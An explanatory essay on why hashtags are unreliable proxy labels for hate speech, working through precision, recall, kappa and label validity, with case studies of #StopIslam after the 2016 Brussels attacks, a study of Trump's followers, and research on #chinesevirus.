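# Hashtags as labels for hate speech: why they mislead, and how label validity changes measured results

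## What a hashtag is asked to stand for

A hashtag is a word or run-together phrase with a # in front of it, which a social media platform turns into a link to other posts with the same tag. The American blogger Chris Messina proposed the convention on Twitter in 2007 to group messages by subject, and other platforms adopted it. Hate speech, loosely, is language that attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or a nationality. People who want to measure how much hate speech there is online, or train a program to recognise it, sometimes start from posts that carry a hostile-looking hashtag. If they label a post hateful because of its tag alone, they are using the tag as a proxy label, which is a label based on an easily observed sign instead of a judgement about the post itself. The alternative is a hand label, which a person gives after reading the post and applying written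 guidelines.

People tag posts for several reasons, and agreeing with the words of the tag is only one of them. *Language in Our Time* (2019) describes how hashtags went from a tool for finding information to a way of spreading brand slogans and promoting political movements such as #blacklivesmatter. *#Bigbirds Never Die* (2013) points out that a tag can name a topic, like #iPhone, or show membership in a group, like #VoteForObama. A tag can also link a post to a running discussion or express a feeling, like #sad (*Beyond Social Media Analytics*, 2020). Someone who wants to answer a slogan also has a good reason to repeat its tag, because anyone who follows the tag may see the reply.

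Researchers use hashtags mainly to keep costs down. Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022) note in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection* that hate speech is very rare in random samples. A team that reads posts at random therefore spends most of its effort on harmless ones, while platforms' search tools return posts by keyword or hashtag at little expense. Bhandari (2023) points out in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* that a keyword search cannot isolate hateful tweets that are also sarcastic, and that checking each tweet by hand does not scale to thousands. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive text and found that 73 relied on keywords or hashtags to select posts.

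### Finding posts and labelling them

Researchers use hashtags either to retrieve posts or to label them. In retrieval, people read and label the posts found with the hashtag, so selecting posts this way does not in itself misclassify any as hateful. In labelling, the hashtag itself is the label and nobody reads the post.

Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) did both in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, a study of whether a tweet's writer favours or opposes a target such as Hillary Clinton or legal abortion, which they call stance. They collected over two million tweets by searching Twitter for hashtags like #GOHILLARY. They kept the tweets that had the hashtag at the end, deleted it, and had at least eight people judge each tweet in a sample. Up to this point, the hashtag only determined which tweets these people saw.

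They then tried distant supervision, which means training a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) on examples labelled automatically from some indicator in or around the text. The method is also common outside social media. In one version, a program labels names in a text by looking them up in a database. This procedure gives a noise level of 31.3 per cent in *NoiseBench* (2024), a benchmark for studying label errors. Such labels are quicker and cheaper to produce than hand labels but tend to contain more errors, and *A Survey on Recent Approaches for Natural Language Processing in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2020) warns that training on them directly can make a classifier worse.

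Mohammad and colleagues took 555 tweets that had originally carried a partisan hashtag and compared the stance of the tag with the stance the readers had chosen. The two matched 68.3 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, so the tag was informative but still wrong about once in three. The readers never saw the tag, so some mismatches may be tweets in which it was the only clue. Adding hashtag-labelled tweets to the training data improved the classifier's results for Clinton but lowered its average score across the five targets from 58.3 to 56.5 out of 100. A slogan can be a much less accurate label. Ebrahimi, Yazdavar and Sheth (2017), in *On the Challenges of Sentiment Analysis for Dynamic Events*, found that only 43 per cent of tweets with #Imwithher, a slogan of Clinton's own supporters, were positive about her, and that people used the tag sarcastically in 27 per cent.

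Researchers have used the same shortcut for hate speech. *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech* (2017) describes a system that uses slurs to label tweets automatically and then learns from its own output. The main danger is that early errors feed into later labels and the category drifts. A larger study, *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), analyzed 110 million messages from the social network Parler and counted a message as hate speech if it contained any term from a published dictionary. To check this method, the researchers had a language model rate 1,000 messages for hatefulness. Messages with a listed term averaged 2.39 and the others 1.48. The gap is sizeable, but it does not show what share of the messages with a listed term are hateful, and a count of hate speech depends on that share.

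### Four steps from the tag to hate

Labeling a post as hate speech because it has a particular hashtag assumes four things: the post contains the term, its author endorses the term, the target is a protected group (people who share a characteristic such as religion or nationality) rather than a government or a policy, and the hostility meets a stated definition of hate speech. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the ones before it are true. Suppose a country called Valdia is the target of a hostile hashtag, #StopValdia.

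Even the first claim, which looks simple, can be wrong. For example, a careless search for the string #StopValdia will return the post "Collecting blankets for families who lost their homes. #StopValdiaWildfires", because the longer tag begins with the shorter one.

The second fails in "Somebody painted #StopValdia on the bakery last night. We're scrubbing it off at noon, bring a brush." Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them, and this author only mentions the slogan. The post is counterspeech, and it repeats hateful words while opposing them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply to it, and the longest run of text that a pair shared averaged 3.4 words. Matching words will therefore pick up both the harmful statements and the replies that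 oppose them, and people writing online often leave out the quotation marks that would help separate the two. Software of the time could still make this mistake when it read the whole sentence. GPT-4 took mention for use in 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech. *Hate Lingo* (2018) left an entire hashtag, #istandwithhatespeech, out of most of its analysis because the tweets under it discussed hate speech without being hate speech.

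For the post "Valdia's parliament has jailed another newspaper editor. Sanctions now. #StopValdia", the second claim is true, since the author plainly means the slogan, but the third is false. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* does not count communication about states, their offices, symbols and officials as hate speech, nor communication about religious leaders and tenets of faith. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, covers attacks on people, not on concepts or institutions, and it permits criticism of immigration policies. When a hashtag names a country or a religion, only the rest of the post can show whether the target is people or a state, institution or belief.

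Readers can reasonably disagree about the fourth example. "Valdians always play their music too loud on the beach. #StopValdia" is an unfriendly remark about a nationality. It is not hate speech under a definition that requires a threat, a dehumanising comparison or a call for exclusion. But a strict reader might say it is under the United Nations definition, which includes pejorative language about a group on the basis of who they are.

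A post that called Valdians vermin and demanded that they be driven out of the country would pass all four. Someone who counts hashtags with that careless search groups it with the blankets, the bakery, the editor and the beach.

### What the author meant

For the second step, a reader can often see endorsement in the post itself. The author's intention is a separate matter. Someone who posts the line about vermin as a joke has still posted it. A person who loathes Valdians, meanwhile, may never write anything worse than the complaint about music. Whether a post contains a term, whether it is hateful and what its author intended are different questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

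Readers have to infer intention from what people say and do, and a short post gives them very little evidence. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content on social media* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) describes this inference as exceptionally hard for humans and even harder for algorithms. One of its examples is a mock threat to kill someone over unwashed dishes, which a widely used toxicity classifier flagged as a real threat. Someone who lived with the author would recognize the joke, but the people who label datasets don't have that familiarity. Fortuna and colleagues point out that labelers usually cannot ask the author anything, so they have to make assumptions.

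Wang, Koneru and colleagues reviewed 42 dataset papers and found that 20 mentioned intent in their labelling procedure and only 15 gave labellers any context, such as the surrounding conversation. Context helps labellers judge intent, but two people can read the same context differently. Platforms also have difficulty judging intent when they enforce their rules. Meta allows people to repeat slurs to condemn them if their intention is clear, but says it may remove the post if it is not.

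### Counting the errors

Suppose a reader goes through 100 posts about Valdia, applying written guidelines, and somebody then sorts the posts by hashtag. The numbers are invented.

| | Hand label: hateful | Hand label: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries #StopValdia | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Does not carry it | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of posts in a given population that are hateful, here 20 in 100. The hashtag's precision is the share of posts carrying it that are hateful, here 12 of 40, or 30 per cent. Its recall is the share of all hateful posts that carry it, here 12 of 20, or 60 per cent. Low precision means that many posts with the tag are harmless, and low recall means that the tag misses many hateful posts.

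The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.30 × 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.40

One might prefer to ask simply how often the hashtag and the reader agree. They agree on 64 posts, the 12 and the 52, which sounds respectable until one notices that calling every post harmless would agree with the reader on 80. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Write p_o for the agreement observed and p_e for the agreement to expect if the two sets of labels were unrelated but kept their totals. The hashtag marks 40 per cent of the posts and the reader 20 per cent, so by chance both would say "hateful" for 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 of the posts and both "not hateful" for 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, which makes p_e = 0.56. Then:

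kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.64 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so 0.18 is poor.

Researchers more often calculate kappa between two human readers to measure reliability, which is how far repeated or independent labelling gives the same answer. Label validity is how far a label records what it is said to record, here hateful content. A label can easily be reliable without being valid. Running the same search for #StopValdia twice over the same posts will give identical results and a kappa of 1, but 28 of the 40 posts will still be harmless. People can also agree on labels that are not valid. Fortuna and colleagues imagine three annotators who all agree that cats are better than dogs, which shows only what the annotators prefer. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) makes a similar argument about language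 models used as labellers, saying that a close match with human labels does not by itself show that a model is tracking the intended concept. The hand labels in the table could also be invalid, and any errors in them would affect the precision figure of 30 per cent.

Validity also depends on what one wants to conclude. In psychometrics, the theory of psychological testing, validity is the evidence for interpreting a score in a particular way, not a fixed property of the test. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) applies this view to hate speech classifiers. #StopValdia might be a good label for "took part in the argument about Valdia", even if it is a poor label for hate speech. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which researchers have used toxicity scores from Google's popular Perspective API to study hate speech, although toxicity covers rude or unreasonable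 language in general.

### Hateful under which definition

The fourth step called for a stated definition, and there are many to choose from. The United Nations acknowledges that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions from research papers, platform rules, official documents and two chatbots, and broke them down into 14 elements. Nearly all the definitions name a form of communication, a target and some objectionable content. The researchers add a fourth basic element, the characteristic for which the target is attacked, because without it hate speech is hard to tell from merely offensive language. Only some of the definitions include other elements, such as implicit hate or the harm that may follow.

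Definitions of hate speech also differ in whether they mention intent. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reproduces the definitions behind two well-known datasets. The definition for a dataset of tweets includes language "intended to be derogatory", while the one for comments on Fox News stories covers language that "explicitly or implicitly threatens or demeans" and doesn't mention intent. Of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 23 had no definition, 71 used an existing one and 41 had their own.

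Giving a classifier a definition of hate speech can change many of its decisions while barely changing its summary score. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) compared the decisions of several classifiers with and without a dataset's definition. Supplying the definition changed between 2.8 and 27.9 per cent of the decisions. In one case 19.1 per cent changed, but the F1 score, averaged over the hateful and non-hateful classes, moved by only 0.7 points because the corrections and the new errors nearly cancelled out.

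Definitions also change over time. In January 2025 Meta rewrote its rules, and Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) reported that users could now call ethnic groups "filth" or compare women to household objects. The rewrite also dropped a specific ban on claims that some people are responsible for Covid-19 or are spreading it, according to Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections*. A post blaming Valdians for the pandemic broke that ban in 2024, so two careful readers, one using the old rules and one the new, could label it differently without either making an error.

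## StopIslam: a hostile hashtag spread by its critics

#StopIslam is a real counterpart to the invented #StopValdia. On 22 March 2016, bombers killed 32 people in Brussels and injured about 300, and Islamic State claimed responsibility. In the next 24 hours, Twitter users posted or reposted #StopIslam 412,353 times, with a peak of almost 40,000 an hour. Many of them were complaining about the hashtag, so anyone who used it as a proxy label for hate speech would have counted their complaints as hostility toward Muslims.

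For *Tactical interventions in online hate speech*, Poole, Giraud and de Quincey (2021) used a commercial service that supplied every tweet with the tag for about 40 days, beginning just before the attacks. It delivered 551,400 tweets. After they removed spam, 302,342 remained, of which 66,764 were original tweets and 235,578 were retweets. The count for the first 24 hours is larger than this spam-free 40-day total, presumably because it still includes spam. Spam made up about 45 per cent of the tweets delivered, so a raw count of the hashtag would have been far too high, whatever the genuine tweets meant.

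The most shared tweet, with 6,643 retweets, began "y'all are tweeting #StopIslam when" and continued with a picture about white supremacism. Another popular tweet asked why #StopIslam was trending and said it should be #StopISIS. A third user asked why anyone would stop the Muslim boys next door, who brought soup whenever the user was ill. Twitter's list of trending topics depends on how much people use a tag, whatever they use it for, so each complaint that #StopIslam was trending helped to keep it there. Some users noticed this and asked others to stop using the tag.

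Researchers call such a takeover "hijacking". The New York Police Department once invited people to post friendly photographs under #myNYPD, and critics posted pictures of police violence instead. Opponents of #StopIslam hijacked it in much the same way, though that hashtag was hostile from the start.

### Reading the most shared tweets

The team took the 5,000 most shared tweets and dropped those whose accounts no longer existed, which left 4,263. One researcher read them and recorded whether each was against Muslims, in line with the tag's original meaning, or opposed that message. The project leader checked the coding. They counted 1,948 tweets against Muslims, 2,247 opposing the hashtag and 68 that fitted neither group. The hashtag's precision as a label for anti-Muslim tweets was 1,948 / 4,263, or about 46 per cent.

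Precision differed a great deal between countries. The table leaves out the 68 tweets that took neither side.

| Location of user | Against Muslims | Opposing the hashtag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,023 | 297 | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 105 | 331 | 24.1% |
| Elsewhere or unknown | 820 | 1,619 | 33.6% |
| All | 1,948 | 2,247 | 46.4% |

These figures are for anti-Muslim tweets, a wider category than hate speech. Of the 4,263 tweets, 704 were mainly about Islam as a negative force and another 209 were mainly about the political left. Under the United Nations definition of hate speech, which leaves out criticism of a religion, precision would probably be below 46 per cent.

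The most shared tweets are also not a random sample of tweets with the hashtag. Only one of the top ten was against Muslims, compared with 41 (27 per cent) of the top 150, which Poole and colleagues read more closely, and 46 per cent of the full set of 4,263. Because hostile tweets became more common further down the ranking, they may have been more common still among the tens of thousands of tweets that hardly anyone shared. One anti-Islam blogger used the tag 93 times. But plenty of ordinary users must have posted complaints about the hashtag that nobody shared. The researchers did not read these little-shared tweets, so the 46 per cent should not be applied to them.

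Deleted accounts could also have affected the 46 per cent figure. The researchers lost 737 of their 5,000 tweets this way and noticed that Twitter had removed a lot of offensive content since the attacks. If the missing tweets were more hostile than the rest, the hashtag's real precision among the most shared tweets was somewhat higher.

The share of anti-Muslim content also depends on whether one counts tweets or retweets. The one anti-Muslim tweet made up 10 per cent of the top ten tweets. It received only 1,500 of their roughly 26,400 retweets, or 6 per cent. A researcher studying what people wrote would need a different sample from one studying what people saw.

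The hashtag also had a recall problem. Poole and colleagues found that the comments under the top 150 tweets mostly supported the original anti-Muslim message in 97 cases and mostly opposed it in 18. A user who normally posted about fashion and music wrote that terrorism was the problem, not Islam, and gave up arguing after many hostile replies. Replies do not have to repeat a tweet's hashtag, so a search for #StopIslam could find the friendly tweet and miss the abuse underneath it.

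### Why the sentiment tool failed

Before relying on readers, the researchers tried sentiment analysis. Their program judged each tweet's tone by looking up its words in a dictionary of positive and negative terms. It classed many tweets defending Muslims as negative because they called the hashtag or its users "stupid" or "ignorant". It classed 83 per cent of the tweets as neutral because they contained both positive and negative words.

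The program could find a negative word but could not identify its target. In "why is this hateful hashtag trending?", which the researchers give as a typical example, "hateful" describes the hashtag, but a tweet attacking Muslims could use the same word about them. A better dictionary would not have solved this, because the same word can be aimed at either target.

Sarcasm caused the opposite error. The ninth most shared tweet called #StopIslam Islamophobic and described Islam as a religion of peace, but its author had attached a chart attributing most terrorism to Islamists. This was the only anti-Muslim tweet in the top ten, and its sarcasm was clear only from the chart. A modern language model would classify the first kind of tweet much better than a word list does, but it would still need to see the chart to classify this one correctly.

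The hashtags that appeared alongside #StopIslam were also a misleading guide to who was using it. Users often combined it with tags such as #Trump2016 and #wakeupamerica, and there was a campaign by the American right whose members retweeted each other heavily. But the most frequent combinations mainly reflect the habits of people who use many tags, and someone making a single complaint about #StopIslam may not add any others.

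### A random sample after the Paris attacks

Magdy, Darwish and Abokhodair (2015) used human labels, rather than a hashtag's meaning, to measure opinion after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, four months before Brussels. *Quantifying Public Response towards Islam on Twitter after Paris Attacks* draws on 8.36 million tweets collected over 50 hours following the attacks. Of these, 912,694 mentioned Islam or Muslims in seven languages, and the team drew a random sample in each language. At least three people labelled each sampled tweet as defending Islam or Muslims, attacking them over the events in Paris, or neutral. The labellers agreed 77.7 per cent of the time on average.

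After weighting the languages by size, the researchers estimated that 55.6 per cent of the tweets defended Muslims and 21.5 per cent attacked them. Because the samples were random, these percentages describe the whole collection of tweets about Islam, whereas the 46 per cent for #StopIslam cannot be applied to all tweets with that hashtag. But the percentages do not measure hate speech. For example, the labellers counted a tweet by Donald Trump as an attack because it asked why President Obama would not use the term "Islamic Terrorism".

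Magdy and colleagues also listed common hashtags that expressed positive or negative attitudes to Muslims. #StopIslam was on the negative list with 1,598 uses, but they did not report how many of those tweets attacked anyone. They found that "the Muslim" in another tag on that list, #ImpeachTheMuslim, was Obama, who is a Christian. The tag insults him by treating "Muslim" as an accusation, but it also calls for the impeachment of a head of government. A reader would have to decide how to label that, a decision that labeling by hashtag alone skips.

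### When the error changes with the news

*Contesting #stopIslam* (Poole, de Quincey and Giraud, 2018) reports that the counterspeech lasted only 24 hours, while anti-Muslim use of the hashtag continued at a lower volume. When the researchers looked at the hashtag again after the 2017 attacks in Manchester and London, they found it wholly anti-Muslim. They give no counts for 2017, so "wholly" is best read as an impression, but the shift toward anti-Muslim use is clear. The hashtag was a poor label for hostility on its busiest day but a much better one on quiet days.

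This is an example of differential error, meaning that the label's error rate changes with the thing being compared, such as time, country or group. A constant error rate is less harmful. If half the posts with a hashtag are hateful every day, the count of posts is twice the number of hateful ones, but when the count doubles, the number of hateful posts has doubled too. If the share changes from day to day, a change in the count no longer shows how much the number of hateful posts changed.

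Suppose that there is a bombing and many people blame Valdians for it. The numbers are invented.

| | Posts with #StopValdia | Hateful posts among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Day after the bombing | 4,000 | 800 | 20% |
| A month later | 250 | 225 | 90% |

The day after the bombing, there are 20 times as many posts with the hashtag as on an ordinary day, but only five times as many hateful ones. Most of the increase comes from people defending Valdians. Over the following month, the total falls by 94 per cent, close to its ordinary level, but hateful posts fall by only 72 per cent and are still more numerous than before the bombing. A chart of the hashtag would therefore exaggerate both the rise in hatred and its later decline.

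Recall can change as well. If N is the number of posts with the hashtag, p its precision and r its recall, then:

all hateful posts = N × p / r

For the 100 posts about Valdia in the previous section, this gives 40 × 0.30 / 0.60 = 20, which is the correct count. When a hashtag is trending, people who would have posted something hateful anyway may add it so that more people see their posts, which raises recall. In that case, hateful posts with the hashtag increase faster than hateful posts in general, and even the fivefold increase in the table is too high.

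Magdy and colleagues found 1,598 uses of #StopIslam in 50 hours after Paris and 412,353 in 24 hours after Brussels, which is 258 times as many. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since Twitter limited how many tweets the Paris team could collect and the Brussels figure probably includes spam. As a rough check, if every use after Paris was hostile and only 46 per cent were after Brussels, hostile uses would still have grown about 119-fold. Hostility under the tag therefore almost certainly rose steeply, although critics' tweets made the increase look larger than it was.

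Counting a hashtag can also distort comparisons between countries. Among the most shared tweets that took a side, the United States had 1,320 and the United Kingdom 436, a ratio of about three to one. For tweets against Muslims, the ratio was nearly ten to one. A count of the hashtag would have made the gap in anti-Muslim tweets look much smaller than it was.

### Hashtags in a study of Trump's followers

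In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, Müller and Schwarz (2023) asked whether social media can amplify hostility to minorities. They report that Trump's tweets about Muslims predict more "xenophobic tweets by his followers", which they measured partly by counting tweets containing #StopIslam or #BanIslam.

In the working paper of the same title, Mueller and Schwarz (2022) drew a random one per cent of Trump's followers, about 630,000 users, and collected more than 115 million of their tweets. For each day of 2017, they counted the tweets with either hashtag and compared the counts with the number of tweets Trump had sent about Muslims.

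A simple comparison of this kind could be misleading, because an event in the news might prompt both Trump and his followers to tweet. The economists therefore used the days when Trump played golf, which can help to isolate the effect of his tweets if golf affects what his followers write only through what he tweets. He averaged 0.22 negative tweets about Muslims on golf days and 0.10 on other days, although his total number of tweets barely changed. With this method, a typical increase in his tweets about Muslims (one standard deviation) went with a 75 per cent rise in followers' use of the two hashtags, whereas the simple comparison implies a rise of about 16 per cent. The economists call this part of their work suggestive.

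They chose the hashtags because they considered them "clearly anti-Muslim" and common on Twitter, citing a report by the British think tank Demos. According to NSMNSS's *anti islamic content on twitter* (2017), a summary on a blog about social media research, Demos found a group of about 64,000 users engaged in anti-Islam politics whose hashtags included both #banIslam and #stopIslam. This shows that hostile users use the tags, but a measure of xenophobia needs evidence that most users of the tags are hostile. Demos had not read all its tweets either; an algorithm decided which ones were derogatory, according to Equally Ours' *Demos analysis*.

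Mueller and Schwarz were much more careful with Trump's own tweets. They labelled a random 5,000 by hand, trained a classifier on them, and added tweets containing words such as "muslim" and "mosque". They then read every selected tweet and removed 24. In one of those, Trump quoted Senator Bernie Sanders promising that Americans would not hate Muslims, and added "I fully agree!" They describe no similar check of the followers' hashtag tweets, where the same mistake could occur.

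Not all of Trump's followers supported him, since journalists and opponents followed him too. If his tweets about Muslims provoked some of them into attacking #StopIslam by name, the count would rise on the days he tweeted, and the authors would record the protest as xenophobia. That would be differential error, which collecting more tweets would not remove. The authors also present a chart of the two hashtags' use from 2010 to 2017, a period that includes the day after the Brussels attacks, as clear evidence of negative sentiment towards Muslims.

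The 75 per cent estimate has a good defence because it uses only data from 2017. The counterspeech of March 2016 was long over by then, and Poole and colleagues found the hashtag wholly anti-Muslim after the 2017 attacks. Even in the sample after Brussels, precision among users in the United States was 77.5 per cent, and it was probably higher among Trump's followers, who are more likely than the average user to agree with him.

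The estimate depends on whether precision changes when Trump tweets, so high average precision is not quite enough. Suppose precision is normally 90 per cent. It would have to drop to about 51 per cent (0.90 / 1.75) to account for the whole 75 per cent rise without any increase in hateful tweets. Such a drop is possible, as Brussels shows, but it would take a large protest among his followers each time. A drop to 77 per cent would be enough to account for the 16 per cent rise. The question could be largely settled by having people read a few hundred tweets from days with and without a Trump tweet about Muslims, without knowing which were which.

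The paper's findings about hate crime are based on police reports to the FBI, not on hashtags, despite its title. Police forces reported a crime as a hate crime after an officer at the scene and then a specially trained reviewer had judged that bias was a motive. To estimate Twitter's effect, the paper compares counties where people joined around the time of the South by Southwest festival in March 2007, when the platform took off, with counties where the festival's Twitter followers had joined earlier. It reports that a typical increase in a county's Twitter use went with a 32 per cent larger rise in anti-Muslim hate crimes after Trump began his presidential campaign, and that hate crimes increased about two days after his tweets about Muslims. Victims and police miss many hate crimes, so the data contain errors, but people's reasons for typing #StopIslam cannot affect the data.

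The same is true of two other results. Trump's followers retweeted his negative tweets about Muslims in large numbers, and the authors had read those tweets. Cable news channels, especially Fox News, mentioned Muslims more often on days when he posted such tweets. The authors found these mentions by keyword, but they used them to measure how much attention Muslims received, so critical and friendly reports both count.

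## chinesevirus and #MAGA: political terms read as signs of hostility

On 16 March 2020 President Trump tweeted that the United States would support airlines and other industries hurt by "the Chinese Virus". Three weeks earlier, the World Health Organization had asked people not to attach places or ethnic groups to the disease. Few people had been using the hashtag #chinesevirus before the tweet, but it soon spread widely on Twitter. The hashtag names a disease, whereas #StopIslam makes a demand. A person could type #chinesevirus to insult Chinese people, to annoy those who objected to it, or simply because the president had used the term.

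The epidemiologist Yulin Hswen and colleagues examined #chinesevirus in a 2021 study. Kurtzman (2021) reports in *Trump's 'Chinese Virus' Tweet Linked to Rise of Anti-Asian Hashtags on Twitter* that the team analysed hashtags instead of whole tweets because earlier research had linked hashtags to hate groups and hate crimes. The team also gave the best general argument for treating hashtags as labels. They wrote that people typically use a hashtag to show agreement or solidarity and avoid those they find disagreeable, much as drivers choose bumper stickers. If that is right, a coder who understands the hashtag already knows where its author stands. The hashtag might even be a better guide than the sentence before it, since it can reveal sarcasm, as tone of voice does in speech.

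### Where the comparison fails

A political hashtag commits its author for only one tweet, whereas a bumper sticker stays on a car for years. People also use their opponents' hashtags to put arguments in front of the opponents' supporters. Most of the widely shared tweets with #StopIslam opposed it for this reason. Mohammad and colleagues, who sorted political hashtags by the side they appeared to take, warned that it is "not uncommon" for a tweet with a hashtag favouring a target to oppose that target.

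A tweet can also have hashtags from both sides. *Wearing Masks Implies Refuting Trump?* (2023), a study of opinions about Trump during the pandemic and the 2020 election, therefore scored each tweet on its ratio of supporting to opposing hashtags. When a hashtag's stance was unclear, the researchers read 20 random tweets containing it before assigning it to a side. Twenty tweets are too few for a precise error rate, but they would probably have revealed the complaints under #StopIslam on the day after the Brussels attacks. However, the researchers skipped this check for hashtags that seemed obvious, such as #trumpisaloser, and #StopIslam would have seemed obvious too. Only about 15 per cent of their tweets had any hashtag, so most could not be labelled this way.

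#chinesevirus is also difficult to interpret because it is a name and doesn't state a position that its user could agree with. Someone who sincerely uses #StopIslam wants Islam stopped, whereas a sincere user of #chinesevirus need only believe that the virus has something to do with China.

The evidence about hate crimes is also weaker than it looks. Hswen's team cited Müller and Schwarz to link hashtags such as #BanIslam to crimes against Muslims, but that paper's hate-crime results are not based on hashtags.

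### Counting the hashtags beside #chinesevirus

Hswen's team tested whether #chinesevirus was prejudiced by comparing the other hashtags people used with it to those people used with #covid19. This is better than deciding in advance.

The researchers collected English-language tweets containing #covid19 or #chinesevirus from 9 to 23 March 2020, about a week before and after Trump's tweet. The sample had 668,597 tweets and 1,273,141 hashtags. Two research assistants independently coded each hashtag as anti-Asian or other, without knowing which group it came from. They agreed on 93.7 per cent, and a third coder settled the disagreements. In the #chinesevirus group, 50.4 per cent of hashtags were anti-Asian, compared with 19.7 per cent in the #covid19 group.

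The team also compared the periods before and after Trump's tweet. The last row of this table adds the two groups together.

| Group | Hashtags before | Anti-Asian share | Hashtags after | Anti-Asian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #chinesevirus | 3,956 | 56.3% | 773,896 | 50.4% |
| #covid19 | 48,642 | 20.2% | 446,647 | 19.7% |
| Both | 52,598 | 22.9% | 1,220,543 | 39.1% |

The anti-Asian share fell in each group but rose sharply in the two combined, because the #chinesevirus group, which had the higher share all along, grew from 8 per cent of the hashtags to 63 per cent. The team put tweets with both hashtags in both groups, so the combined figures count some tweets twice. After the tweet, the #chinesevirus group had 175 times as many anti-Asian hashtags as before, and 222 times as many other hashtags. So the newcomers to #chinesevirus were, if anything, slightly less inclined to add hostile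 hashtags than the people who had used it before the president did.

Hswen's team thought the fall from 56.3 to 50.4 per cent too small to matter. It is small compared with the growth in volume, but it is what one would expect if some of the newcomers were critics of the name or had picked it up without much thought. One of the team's examples is a cheerful tweet from 19 March about switching off the morning alarm while working from home, with the hashtags #quarantine and #chinesevirus.

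### Half of the hashtags, but how many tweets?

The 50.4 per cent figure is a share of hashtags, not tweets, and is compatible with almost any share of #chinesevirus tweets being hostile to Asians.

Kurtzman writes that users who adopted #chinesevirus were far more likely to pair it with racist hashtags, but the data would look the same if a minority of them posted long strings of racist hashtags. Suppose ten people each post a harmless tweet with #chinesevirus and #quarantine, and one person posts an abusive tweet with #chinesevirus and ten hostile hashtags. Half of the 20 accompanying hashtags are hostile, but only one of the 11 tweets is. If ten people each post an abusive tweet with #chinesevirus, #quarantine and one hostile hashtag, half of the accompanying hashtags are again hostile, but so is every tweet. People who post long strings of hashtags are common on Twitter, and each of them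 counts many times in a study like Kurtzman's.

The analysis also left out tweets whose only hashtag was #chinesevirus. These could have been milder than the rest, since the users were not trying to reach a wider audience, or they could have expressed all their hostility in the text. The analysis could not tell which, because it relied on accompanying hashtags.

The coders' agreement also doesn't show that a tweet with an anti-Asian hashtag is an anti-Asian tweet. If the 93.7 per cent refers to all uses of hashtags, and each coder marked about 38 per cent of them as anti-Asian, the agreement expected by chance is about 53 per cent and kappa is about 0.87, which is very good reliability. The team got similar results when it reran the analysis with every disagreement counted as anti-Asian, and then with none, but this is also a test of reliability.

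The coders looked at tweets and neighbouring hashtags to interpret each hashtag, which must have prevented some mistakes. But two people cannot have read the tweet around each of 1.27 million hashtags, so they presumably gave each distinct hashtag one label for all its uses. Reading this context could also have undone the blinding, because a coder would have seen which group a tweet belonged to unless somebody had hidden #chinesevirus.

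The study does show that people did not use the two names interchangeably in March 2020. A few doubtful codes could not explain the difference between 50.4 and 19.7 per cent, and people who wanted to attach hostile hashtags to the disease clearly preferred #chinesevirus. Hswen told Kurtzman that the results "may be a proxy of growth in anti-Asian sentiment", and they do not support a much stronger claim.

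### A government, an ideology and a people

Some of the hashtags coded as anti-Asian, such as #disgustingchinese, clearly are, but others are ambiguous. #commieflu refers to an ideology, and its target could be the Chinese Communist Party. #makethecommiechinesepay combines an ideology with a nationality and calls for punishment. One person might add it to a tweet demanding that Beijing compensate other countries, and another to a tweet about the family who run the local takeaway. A reader would need only a few more words from each tweet to tell the two uses apart.

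The coders put criticism of Chinese policy on Hong Kong, Taiwan and Tibet under "other", along with conspiracy stories such as #wuhancoverup. Hswen's team considered this cautious because it probably led them to underestimate hostility to Asians. However, their definition of anti-Asian also covered hostility to the region and support for punishing Asian countries. A call for sanctions on China could therefore count as anti-Asian, although the United Nations definition of hate speech excludes communication about states. The published examples also omit near-synonyms such as #chinavirus. People often typed these alongside #chinesevirus, so the 50.4 per cent figure could depend a good deal on how the coders treated them.

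The wider category has some justification, because hostility to a government can hide hostility to a people, and a Chinese American who reads #commieflu may not find the distinction comforting. That is a reason to read the tweets, but it doesn't justify putting everyone who was angry with the Chinese government in the same category.

### When critics write "racist"

*In the Eyes of the Beholder* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2020) compared whole tweets. Between 23 March and 5 April 2020, the team collected 2.6 million tweets that used "Chinese virus" or its hashtag and 69.6 million that used neutral names, discarding any that used both. They then ran a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together, on half a million tweets of each kind.

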